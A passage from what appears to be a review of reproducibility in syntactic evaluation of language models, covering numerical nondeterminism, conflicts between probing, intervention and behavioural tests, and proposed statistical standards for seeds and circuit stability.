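Fixed-sentence tests use the model's probabilities directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these probabilities vary on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. Each test prompt was run 50 times in BF16 alongside other randomly chosen prompts, and the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens were recorded at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 90% figure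 is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because most of the ten tokens had a probability close to zero and so had little room to vary.

The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. If only two tokens compete, and p is the probability of one of them, a small change in the difference between their logits has this effect:

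change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in the logit difference

A change of 0.1 in the logit difference moves a probability of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 percentage points.

Small numerical errors can reverse comparisons between rare words. Suppose a model gives "disgusts" a probability of 0.000011 and "disgust" 0.000010. An error may barely change either probability in absolute terms, but an agreement test depends on their ratio. Their log probabilities differ by less than 0.1, so a change of 0.1 in either one could reverse the result. This matters for tests on long verb lists like Newman's, where many verbs are improbable.

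The amount of variation was almost the same on all four accelerators, but Fu and colleagues compared runs only within each accelerator, so the probabilities may still have differed between accelerators. They also found that variation increased with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured it differently. They compared batch sizes across runs with different numbers of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used one GPU and changed the accompanying prompts. Neither result supports a general rule that larger or smaller batches are safer.

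### How many minimal pairs could flip

In a minimal-pair test, the model reads the same words every time, so a change on one pair can't affect the next. Rounding can reverse a pair only if the two sentences were nearly tied. For each pair, let

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

Let ε be the largest change in any pair's margin when the researcher moves from one set-up to another. Only pairs with a margin between −ε and +ε can change their result, which limits the possible scores:

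lowest score = (correct pairs − correct pairs with a margin within ε of zero) / all pairs

highest score = (correct pairs + wrong pairs with a margin within ε of zero) / all pairs

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 pairs right, and 8 of the correct pairs and 4 of the wrong ones have margins within ε of zero. Its score must then lie between 89.2% and 90.4%. (Exact ties are possible in BF16, so the researcher also has to decide how to count them.)

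The researcher can measure ε by scoring the same pairs on two GPUs or at two batch sizes. A typical change is too small to serve as the limit. For example, *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports scoring the options of 225 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-4B, first one at a time and then in batches of eight. The median change in an option's score was 0.25, but the largest was 1.75. Five or six answers changed, depending on the method. Repeating the same batches on a small sample changed nothing. Even the largest observed change is strictly a limit only for the pairs and set-ups tested.

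Whole-sentence scores should be noisier than scores for the critical word because they add up the rounding errors of every scored word. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the typical error in a sum over nine words is three times that for one word. When two sentences are compared, errors on the words before the critical one cancel only if the computer processes both sentences in the same way, which it may not do if they have different numbers of tokens.

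No published study seems to have measured this effect on BLiMP, so its size there has to be inferred. Cooper and colleagues found that moving between GPUs in BF16 changed the logit difference between the two most likely tokens by a median of 0.063. For small x, the share of positions with a difference below x was at most about 0.17x, so about 1% were within 0.063 of a tie. Rounding would reverse the order of the two tokens in about half of these. If BLiMP's margins had the same distribution, about 360 of its 67,000 pairs would change. Gains and losses would mostly cancel, so the overall score would typically move by about 0.03 percentage points. At the same rate, about one pair would change on a 192-pair test, moving the score by about half a percentage point.

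This estimate is rough, since nobody seems to have checked whether BLiMP's margins are distributed that way, but it is far below the 1.6-point variation across training seeds in Yamaguchi's study. Tests of a final checkpoint are probably less sensitive to numerical differences than tests early in training. The typical agreement gap in Yao's Pythia-410M models was about 3.4 by the end of training, more than 50 times Cooper's median change. A model that has barely learned agreement will have many more near-ties.

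Results from other tasks suggest a similar scale. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, reran test items on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 on two types of GPU and got the same result on 385 of 388. The other three were near-ties. The items required the model to give facts from texts, some of which had been corrected, and did not test syntax. With only three changes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed results is about 0.2% to 2.2%. In a second experiment, all 11,900 repeated items agreed, so the rate evidently depends on the items or the machines.

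*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tests text classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2, which are closer to the models used in syntax research. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changed 2 of 192 GPT-2 labels, and switching from FP32 to FP16 changed none. This difference is too small to show that FP16 is safer, although its higher precision makes that likely.

A model's overall accuracy can stay the same even when some of its answers change. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. Changing the GPU or number format barely changed accuracy but did change some individual answers. However, one of their measures, the "sample-level" standard deviation, measures the spread of right and wrong answers across questions, not instability. It would be about 0.44 for any model with 73%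 accuracy, which is close to the values they report.

### Probes and circuits

Probes appear to tolerate rounding well. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and tested them at different batch sizes and in different number formats. The probes classified sentiment and spam, not syntax. When they used activations from the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. Changing the batch size in BF16 altered 0.14% of the probes' predictions, compared with 2.1% of the models' next-token choices. A probe chooses between two classes that are usually well separated, while a model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and the top few are often nearly tied.

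Probes of generated text were much less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of predictions changed when the two runs had produced different text, but only 0.15% changed when the text was the same. Most syntactic probes use fixed sentences, so the lower figures are the better guide to their stability.

Syntactic probes may still be more sensitive than Khatri's. Structural probes rank the distances between words, so a tiny change can swap two links that are almost equally short. Khatri also tested fixed probes on altered activations. Training a new probe on those activations adds another source of variation, which could matter when the training set is as small as the 47 items in Lu's study. Khatri found that accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points between probes trained in different formats, but those probes had thousands of training examples.

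Nobody seems to have measured how much rounding changes a circuit. Edges near the cutoff are the most likely to change, as they are when the examples are redrawn. If the model outputs logits in BF16 steps of 0.125, an edge that changes the agreement gap by 0.05 will appear to change it by either zero or 0.125 on a single example. Averaging over many examples recovers some of the lost detail. ACDC could be more sensitive to rounding than a method that ranks edges, because one changed decision can affect all the later ones.

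### Small differences during training

Training can magnify rounding differences because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a tiny difference in one step affects the steps after it. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 steps. Real differences don't grow at a constant rate, but two runs with the same seed and data can produce different models.

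In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) describe training and inference as sometimes extremely sensitive to the order of floating-point operations. They examine operations in which parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the order can change between runs on the same machine. Khatri cites three earlier studies of neural networks in which such implementation differences caused about as much variation as changing the training seed.

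Because of rounding differences, rerunning a published training script with the published seed may amount to training with a new seed. Published checkpoints are therefore much more useful for syntax research than instructions for recreating them. If a retrained model uses a different attention head for agreement, rounding alone could explain the change.

### Interpretability libraries

Researchers need special software to record and change activations. According to Dumas (2025), the popular library TransformerLens reimplements each type of model to give them all the same interface, but this introduces numerical differences from the original models. NNsight works directly with the original Hugging Face implementation. Dumas's package, *nnterp*, adds a common interface to NNsight and includes tests that researchers can run on their models.

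Implementation differences can shift results systematically, and adding test sentences doesn't average out such shifts. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) compares BF16 on Google's TPU processors with FP16 on NVIDIA's A100, and finds systematic differences of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points in next-token accuracy across four models. The differences were larger for two of the models, partly because the NVIDIA version did some of its arithmetic in FP32. The comparison changed the processor, number format and software together, so it can't separate their effects.

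A circuit found in a reimplemented model may therefore differ slightly from the one in the original. Before searching for a circuit, a researcher can run the test sentences through both versions and compare their margins. If the largest difference is 0.01 and no pair has a margin that small, switching libraries can't change the behavioural score, though it could still change which edges pass a cutoff.

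### What exact repetition costs

The simplest remedy is to run everything in FP32. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in FP32 altered none of about 202,000 probe predictions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. This is a problem for large models that write long answers, but much less so for syntax tests on small models, since the weights of Pythia-410M take up only about 1.6 gigabytes in FP32. Researchers do need to check that the software is actually using FP32. Cooper and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs often run nominal FP32 multiplication in TF32, which rounds the inputs to a 10-bit mantissa.

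FP16 uses fewer computing resources than FP32 and is more precise than BF16, but it can't represent finite values above 65,504. Gemma-3-4B produces activations above that limit, and in Khatri's tests its later layers returned no valid numbers.

Other methods keep the weights in 16 bits:

| Method | What it does | Cost | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Stores most weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32 | Uses 34% less memory than full FP32 | Different GPUs still add in different orders, so rare near-ties can flip |
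| Batch-invariant routines (Thinking Machines Lab) | Keep the order of addition the same at every batch size | About 20% slower matrix multiplication, as Cooper and colleagues report | Results can differ on another type of GPU |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Fixes the order of addition on every GPU and calculates in FP32 | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention and some smaller operations can still differ |

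ReproFuse gave identical results for the main matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. In the full models, only one answer in the evaluation still differed between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to an exact tie and an attention routine they had not replaced. *DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant routines guarantee identical results only if the model, software and device stay the same, which is often impractical for a second team.

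Repeating a result exactly also doesn't make a near-tie informative. If a model's scores for "is" and "are" differ by a margin of 0.001, a deterministic program will favor the same verb every time, but adding the numbers in a different, equally valid order could have favored the other. The margin is better evidence than which verb scored higher, because it shows that the model had almost no preference.

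## Different methods applied to the same question

Even when researchers fix the weights, the sentences, the probe and the arithmetic, two methods can give conflicting results. For example, a probe may consistently recover the subject's grammatical number from a layer, while patching that layer never changes the verb. Both findings are reproducible, but they suggest opposite answers about whether the model has learned agreement.

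### Encoded, used and expressed

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, describe such cases by dividing a model at some layer into a lower part, which turns the sentence into activations, and an upper part, which turns the activations into an output. The activations encode the subject's number if a probe can predict the number from them. The model uses the number if changing it in the activations changes the output, and expresses it if the output favours the correct verb form.

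Probing and editing can give different results because a probe and the upper part of the model may use different features of the same activations. Suppose a layer stores a copy of the subject's grammatical number in each of two neurons, and the probe uses neuron 1 while the rest of the model uses neuron 2. The probe scores 100% and the model chooses the right verbs, but editing neuron 1 has no effect on the model's choices. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes hiding a random part of the activations at each step of the probe's training. The probe then can't rely on one copy, so an edit guided by it should change every copy, including the one the model uses. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) starts from the same problem and notes that most earlier work on number relied on ordinary probes.

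If a model's output depends on the subject's number, some activation must encode that number, because the model computes its output only from its activations. But that activation may be in a layer that wasn't probed, or may encode the number in a form that a linear probe can't decode. A model can also use the subject's number and still predict the wrong verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", an attention head can push the model towards "are" while the singular noun "cabinet" pushes it harder towards "is".

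### Probes and BLiMP scores in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also do better on BLiMP. It covered 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 predict text from left to right, seven read in both directions, and four are T5 models, which combine the two designs.

They trained three linear probes on nearly 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. One was the structural probe, and another was a variant that can only rotate the activations and rescale each dimension. The last, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it also captures the direction of the link. For each model they picked the best layer on treebank sentences and applied that probe to BLiMP's grammatical sentences. (For the rotating variant, they reused the structural probe's best layer.)

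The probe results were repeatable. In GPT-2, the best layers matched those in the earlier study by Eisape and colleagues, and models that scored well with one kind of probe tended to score well with the others. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = a + b × probe score + error

The slope b was 0.13 for both the structural probe and its variant, and zero for the head-word probe. None differed significantly from zero, and probe scores explained at most 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy. With only 32 models, these results don't rule out a modest relationship. The reported p-value for the structural probe implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to +0.30, so models that score ten points higher on the probe could still score three points higher on BLiMP, on average. For subject-verb agreement, the evidence against a useful link is stronger,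 because all three slopes were negative and the structural probe's interval is about −0.31 to +0.09.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regression separately for 13 grammatical phenomena (BLiMP's 12 categories, with one split in two). After correction for multiple tests, the only significant result was for anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "herself" to the noun they refer to, and it appeared for two of the three probes. They suspect that this result is spurious, because a control probe trained to recover similarity of meaning between words, not syntax, also predicted BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms. The control shows that isolated correlations can mislead, but it doesn't explain the anaphor result, since adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope for anaphor agreement almost unchanged.

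### Comparing the two sentence by sentence

A probe's average score includes many links that are irrelevant to the grammatical contrast, so Agarwal and colleagues also tested individual links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". They checked whether the structural probe recovered this link and whether the model preferred the sentence to the version with "aggravates". They repeated this for four difficult paradigms in total, two on agreement and two on questions such as "what" clauses. In three of the four, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

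The meaning of a match rate depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the probe recovers a share p of the edges, the model gets a share m of the pairs right, and the two are unrelated, then

expected match rate = p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − m)

With p at 60% and m at 70%, unrelated outcomes would match 54% of the time, which is close to the observed rates. If both shares were 95%, unrelated outcomes would match 90.5% of the time, so even a high match rate wouldn't show that the two are related. Comparing the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe finds the edge with its accuracy on the rest would be more informative. The agreement results also come from a minority of BLiMP's sentences. Agarwal and colleagues dropped pairs in which the parse doesn't link the subject to the verb that agrees with it, such as "have" in "have alarmed". This left 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one paradigm and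 345 of the 1,000 in the other.

A left-to-right model computes the activation at "aggravate", which the probe needs, only after reading that word. By then, the model has already used the activations of the earlier words to assign "aggravate" a probability. The edge that the probe recovers therefore can't have caused the model's choice of verb, although both might depend on the same knowledge.

In the last comparison, Agarwal and colleagues divided each paradigm's sentences by whether the model got the pair right, and tested whether the probe's average score was higher where the model was right. This was true for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 paradigms. They conclude that the two groups' score distributions overlap substantially for most models in over 85% of paradigms.

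That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports, because failing to find a difference in averages doesn't establish overlap. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 pairs right and the probe's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With only 20 failures, the difference in averages would have to exceed 7 points to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The sentences in a paradigm also have nearly the same structure, so the probe's scores have less room to vary for syntactic reasons.

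Agarwal and colleagues tested only English. An earlier version suggested that the same failure would appear in other languages, but in the published version they say that languages with richer agreement or freer word order could give new insights. They also ran no causal interventions, arguing that their negative result pre-empts the question of whether models use what the probes find. This doesn't follow, because if all 32 models relied on the same syntactic links but stored them in forms that a linear probe recovers with varying success, probe scores would differ between models while BLiMP scores did not.

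A probe trained for a task closer to BLiMP's gives different results. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares sentence probabilities with a probe for grammaticality itself. When both methods were used to pick the better sentence of a pair, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of probabilities to 6.9 points above, depending on the model. The probe did relatively better in larger models, and on some paradigms it outperformed probabilities in nearly all of them. The comparison would therefore have favoured probabilities if it had used only small models, and might have favoured the probe if it had used only large ones.

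### Five methods for "any" and "ever"

In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied five methods to one model and one piece of grammar, negative polarity items. These are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word that permits the item, here the negation, is its licensor. The item must also fall within the licensor's scope, which is why "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is wrong. These items are hard for models in general. In a regression on 1,577 published accuracy scores, Graichen and colleagues found lower scores for negation and polarity items and higher ones for agreement.

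Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of context, such as questions, conditionals and superlatives.

| Method | Task | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | After fine-tuning, label single sentences as acceptable or not | Perfect on familiar contexts; for simple questions left out of training, the correlation with the true labels was 0.58 |
| Strict pairs | Label both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect if the pair differs in the polarity item, worse if it differs in the licensor or scope |
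| Lenient pairs | Give the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect in almost every case |
| Filling a blank | Without fine-tuning, give the right word the higher probability | 76% to 93% for the polarity item, much more variable for the licensor |
| Probing | Detect the item, the licensor or the scope from activations | Nearly perfect for the licensor, inconsistent for scope |

A researcher using only lenient pairs could have reported that BERT's knowledge was near-perfect, while one using only probes could have reported that BERT often misses scope. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT has systematic knowledge of these items, but that the strength of this knowledge varies with the context and the feature tested.

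Both rules use the same classifier's outputs, so the difference between strict and lenient pairs can't come from the model. If the classifier gives the good sentence a 90% chance of being acceptable and the bad one 70%, it passes the lenient test but fails the strict one.

Classification and both pair tests measure what BERT can learn from thousands of labelled examples during fine-tuning, while filling a blank measures what it had learned before. People's ratings matched the intended labels only 82.8% of the time, so the classifier's perfect scores suggest that it may have partly learned the rules of the sentence generator. In the probing tests, a simple model that ignores word order also detected licensors almost perfectly, so BERT's success there doesn't require syntax.

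### Interventions that depended on the probe and the model

Tucker and colleagues went beyond correlation by using probes to edit activations. They started with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They chose one of the two trees and repeatedly adjusted the activations to bring the probe's output closer to it:

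new activations = old activations − small step × gradient of the probe's error on the chosen tree

They then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. If the model uses the features the probe reads, the tree with one phrase should make plural verbs more likely.

The edits worked in a BERT model trained to fill in blanks when they were based on probes for the distance between words in the tree. With a three-layer distance probe, edits toward the plural tree significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers including 6 to 14. Edits based on a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. A team that had tried only the depth probe might have concluded that BERT doesn't use syntax to choose the verb. The multi-layer probes also worked better than the linear one, although researchers commonly prefer linear probes.

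In a second BERT model, fine-tuned to answer questions, Tucker and colleagues found no consistent effects with any probe, even though all the probes recovered syntax well from the model's activations. The effects depended more on which layer they edited than on which syntax tree they chose. They suggest that the model may not use the syntax it encodes, but acknowledge that their results can't prove this. The edits could have missed a copy of the syntactic information that the model does use. The two models also had different test sentences and outputs, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible reason their results differed.

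The positive result from Tucker and colleagues is easier to interpret because they compared edits towards two different trees for the same sentence. Editing activations can disturb a model in ways unrelated to syntax, but a general disturbance wouldn't explain why edits towards one tree made plural verbs more likely than edits towards the other did.

### Answers, readout and probes on the same items

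Disagreement can also come from flaws in the measurements, as in Lu and colleagues' comparison of control verbs. They added a readout that needs no training as an intermediate level between a model's answers and a trained probe. It applies the model's own output layer to the activations at an earlier layer and checks which of the two names scores higher. Across the benchmark, their small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model scored 51.0% on its answers, 66.7% on the readout and 83.3% on the probe. No model reversed this order overall, though their method of selecting the best probe and readout favours it.

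They conclude that models encode who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" but often fail to use this when they answer. They also report that this gap between encoding and answers on "promise" sentences persists in a model with 14 billion weights. However, two of their own checks remove most of the gap: averaging over both orders of the answer options, and testing the probe on verbs absent from its training data. The table shows the results for "promise" sentences, and each answer column includes two question formats.

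| Model | Answers, original formats | Answers, option order balanced | Probe, familiar verbs | Probe, unseen verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8%, 54.2% | 45.8%, 56.2% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 25.0%, 50.0% | 50.0%, 64.6% | 90.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2%, 58.3% | 93.8%, 95.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |

With both corrections, the answers and the probe agree fairly well. Both are close to chance for the small models and above 93% for the large one. The agreement is incomplete because the large model scored only 50.0% in another format without balanced options. Each figure comes from just 24 sentences. Even so, the gap between 25.0% and 90.3% is poor evidence that the small model encodes the right person but answers incorrectly.

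Lu and colleagues also intervened on the small instruction-tuned model by pushing its activations along the direction that the probe had learned. None of the model's 18 wrong answers to "promise" questions changed. They infer that the output layer uses a different direction. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to recognise particular verbs, in which case its direction would have little to do with who leaves.

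Replacing activations with those from other sentences did have an effect. In two models without instruction tuning, it helped most at or near the layer where the probe worked best, but in two instruction-tuned models it helped most ten layers later. This suggests that the best layer for a probe can be the wrong layer for an intervention, though the exact distance between the two is uncertain with so few models and sentences.

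### Is the disagreement a failure?

One could reply that these methods need not agree because they measure different things. Probes measure what a model encodes, interventions measure what it uses, and behavioural tests measure what it expresses. On this view, Agarwal's result does not count against probing any more than it counts against BLiMP.

The reply is correct for narrow claims. "This layer encodes the subject's number" is a claim about what a certain kind of probe can recover, so a low BLiMP score doesn't contradict it. But the reply can't explain every conflict. Strict and lenient pairs apply different rules to the same outputs, and much of the gap that Lu and colleagues found disappears with better controls. The reply can also be tested. If a model encodes number without using it, changing every copy of that number should not change the verb. Until someone tests this, "encoded but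 not used" is only one possible explanation of the disagreement.

| Claim | Conflicting result | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "The layer encodes number" | Patching the layer doesn't change the verb | Yes, because the claim doesn't say that the model uses the number |
| "The model prefers the correct verb in these sentences" | A probe can't find the link between subject and verb | Yes, because the claim concerns only the output |
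| "The model uses this layer's number to choose the verb" | Patching the layer doesn't change the verb | No, unless another route carries the number |
| "A better probe score means better grammar" | Probe scores don't predict BLiMP scores | No, at least for these probes and English |
| "The model knows agreement" | Any of these results | Not as a conclusion from one method |

The claim that a model "knows agreement" is harder to defend because it implies success well beyond the test that produced it. If the claim is inferred from a probe, it implies that the model should also choose the right verbs, so a behavioural failure counts against it. Agarwal and colleagues favour behavioural tests as the "gold standard" for syntactic competence, but simple rules that ignore sentence structure can also do well on BLiMP, so a high score does not by itself establish that competence.

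The claim that a model "knows agreement" becomes testable once a researcher says which sentences and verbs it covers and whether the model must also use the sentence's structure. GPT-2, for example, did much worse on Newman's long verb list than on BLiMP's own verbs, so whether the claim holds depends partly on which verbs it covers.

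## Proposed standards for reproducible evaluation

A claim about agreement may depend on one training run, one sample of sentences or one circuit search, even when researchers specify the sentences, verbs and attention head it covers. Researchers have proposed ways to measure each dependency and to make studies easier to compare and repeat. Some of these proposals date from 2026, and few of the older ones have become routine.

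### Uncertainty from training runs and test sentences

"BERT tracks agreement" can be a claim about one set of weights or about BERT models in general. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) call a trained model the artefact and everything that produced it the procedure, including the design, the training data and how the starting weights are set. To support claims about procedures, they released 25 BERT models with different training seeds, together with the multi-bootstrap, which estimates how far the average accuracy of the tested runs might be from the average over all the runs the procedure could produce. The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each training run and a column for each test item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

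1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw columns in the same way, and use the same columns for every row.
3. Calculate the average of the new table.
4. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval.

An ordinary bootstrap over test items skips the first step, so its interval applies only to the artefacts tested. The size of the difference follows from an approximate formula:

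standard error² ≈ (spread between runs)² / number of runs + (spread between items)² / number of items

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 30 points between items, where an item's accuracy is its average over the runs. With five runs and 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 points. With 100,000 items it only falls to 0.9, because adding items does not reduce the error that comes from differences between runs.

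The way to resample runs for a comparison depends on whether the two groups of models share seeds. If each run has a version with some treatment and a version without it, as in Yamaguchi's study of warm-up training, the researcher resamples the two versions together so that seed differences affecting both cancel. If the groups have unrelated seeds, the researcher resamples each group separately and assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. Sellam and colleagues also allow comparisons with a fixed baseline, such as human accuracy, but the interval then leaves out any error in the baseline. For BLiMP, whose human accuracy of 96.4% comes from 335 pairs, that error is about one point.

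The second step should also change for BLiMP. The multi-bootstrap draws test items one by one, but drawing all the pairs with the same key word as a group would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

### How many training runs are enough

If a score is normally distributed across training runs, the 95% confidence interval for its mean is

mean ± t × s / √n

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger for small samples. With three runs t is 4.30, and with ten it is 2.26.

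| Training runs | Interval, in standard deviations | Interval if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.48 | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | ±1.24 | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.72 | ±1.4 points |
| 25 | ±0.41 | ±0.8 points |

The interval for three runs is more than three times as wide as the interval for ten, partly because the sample is smaller and partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, which requires a larger t value.

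Yao's results for agreement heads in Pythia-410M illustrate this. In the ten final models, the leading head's score averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so the interval for the mean runs from 45% to 71%. The first three seeds scored 65%, 81% and 34%. Their average of 60% is close to the average of all ten, but an interval based on those three alone would run from 1% to 119% and exclude almost no possible score.

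The multi-bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. With three runs, the chance that a resample draws the lowest-scoring run all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so if we ignore the variation between test items, the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. Three independent runs all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so an interval labelled 95% would contain the median only 75% of the time.

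Three pairs of runs can be enough to detect a large, consistent effect, such as the gain in general ability from the warm-up in Yamaguchi's study. The warm-up's effect on agreement changed sign between pairs, so interpreting it would take many more pairs.

No survey seems to have counted how many syntax studies use the multi-bootstrap or an equivalent. Three runs are still common, as in Yamaguchi's study and in Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's work on artificial languages. Wang compared five syntactic language models using one run of each.

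### Stability thresholds for circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend similar checks for circuits, where researchers estimate a set of edges instead of a score. They propose drawing at least 100 bootstrap samples of the example sentences, repeating the whole circuit search on each, and reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 20 edges each would have to share at least 18 edges to reach it. Researchers whose circuits fall short would still publish them, but with a warning about the structure.

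Under the proposed standards, researchers should also justify their search settings and try others. If a mechanism appears only under particular settings, they should disclose this. They should treat the corrupted input the same way. For example, a researcher who corrupts the prompt with random noise should vary the noise strength and report how the circuit changes.

Their recommended measure of how much a circuit's performance varies is less helpful. It is the coefficient of variation of the circuit error, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose one circuit disagrees with the full model on 75% of examples, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and another disagrees on 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The coefficients are 0.04 and 0.5, so the bad circuit looks far steadier than the good one. Papers that report the coefficient must therefore also report the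 average error.

The threshold of 0.8 also does a poor job of separating good circuits from bad ones. In Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap tests, the only combination of model and task that passed was agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit seems to have a single edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found agreement circuits that kept about 90% of the full model's accuracy, but repeated searches on the same kind of noun reached an overlap of 0.8 in only one of their five models. (They compared three fresh draws of sentences, not 100 bootstrap samples, so this is only an approximate test of the rule.)

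These results support the main objection to structural thresholds, that two circuits with different edges can do the same job. Méloux and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. They argue that the instability is too large to leave out of papers, whatever its cause.

The objection applies more to some claims than to others. If a paper names particular edges as the path from "key" to "is", readers need to know whether another search would return the same edges. If it claims only that the model handles rare and common nouns in the same way, the overlap between circuits matters much less than whether a circuit for one works on the other.

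### Transfer tests and repeated searches

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend transfer tests, like the ones they ran on rare and common nouns, before interpreting a structural difference as a difference in mechanism. They also recommend using edge-level scores as the main measure of faithfulness and treating source-level scores as an upper bound.

When a transfer test finds no advantage for a circuit on its own type of sentence, researchers should report the smallest advantage the test could reliably have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their main experiment, on copying, had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

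Transfer tests can also serve as the check on settings that Méloux and colleagues ask for. In the copying experiment, moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but the share of the benefit that carried over from one type of word to another changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The conclusion about shared computation therefore barely depended on the threshold, even though a comparison of edges would have shown large differences between the circuits.

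They also recommend running at least three separate searches, or at least five for models with a billion weights or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in a majority of them. In their copying circuits, 87% to 93% of the edges found for only one type of word appeared in just one of three searches, while 57% to 82% of the edges common to all types appeared in all three. A majority vote therefore removes most of the first group and keeps most of the second.

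The majority vote can fail if the model has several interchangeable routes. If there are three routes and each search keeps one at random, three searches will each keep a different route 22% of the time, and the vote will discard all three. Researchers should test the accuracy of the combined circuit as well as that of the separate ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for agreement and found almost no loss of accuracy.

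Their last recommendation is that studies of several models should report results for each model separately as well as together. Across their five models, circuits that kept a larger share of the model's edges also had more of their edges in common across word types, with a correlation of 0.96. Within each model, the correlation averaged 0.01, so the pooled figure reflected differences between the models.

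Neither set of recommendations has had time to spread. In two other circuit studies from 2026, Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four samples of sentences and Bayat Makou and colleagues from three, far fewer than the proposed 100 resamples. One reason is computing time. ACDC takes almost ten GPU-hours per copying circuit, so 100 resamples would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours. Gradient methods make the proposal feasible, but they also produced the least faithful circuits.

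### Shared tests and categories

Graichen and colleagues had difficulty combining results from 337 papers because the papers often lacked the necessary numbers or defined their categories differently. They ask authors to publish complete results, including scores for every benchmark category, and to fully describe the model, its training data and any prompts.

They also propose a common set of 11 grammatical categories, built from the terms in the papers. Definitions currently vary so much that the same score can count for or against a claim about syntax. For example, some researchers class words like "any" and "ever" under meaning instead of grammar. The review's database is public, and other researchers can add papers through a form, but this only helps if authors report enough to fill in the entries.

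Shared benchmarks would solve part of the problem, but only 42 of the 337 papers used one. Twenty-nine of those used BLiMP. Three used SyntaxGym, a platform that Gauthier and colleagues released in 2020 for running grammatical tests in a standard format.

The format is worth more attention than those three papers suggest. The 34 English test suites that Hu and colleagues assembled in 2020 show how it works. Each suite states in advance which words to score and which inequalities a successful model should satisfy. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" prevents the mistake, and so does writing "who was kicked". To pass this item, a model must satisfy all of these conditions:

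- "found" is less surprising after "forgotten" than after "kicked".
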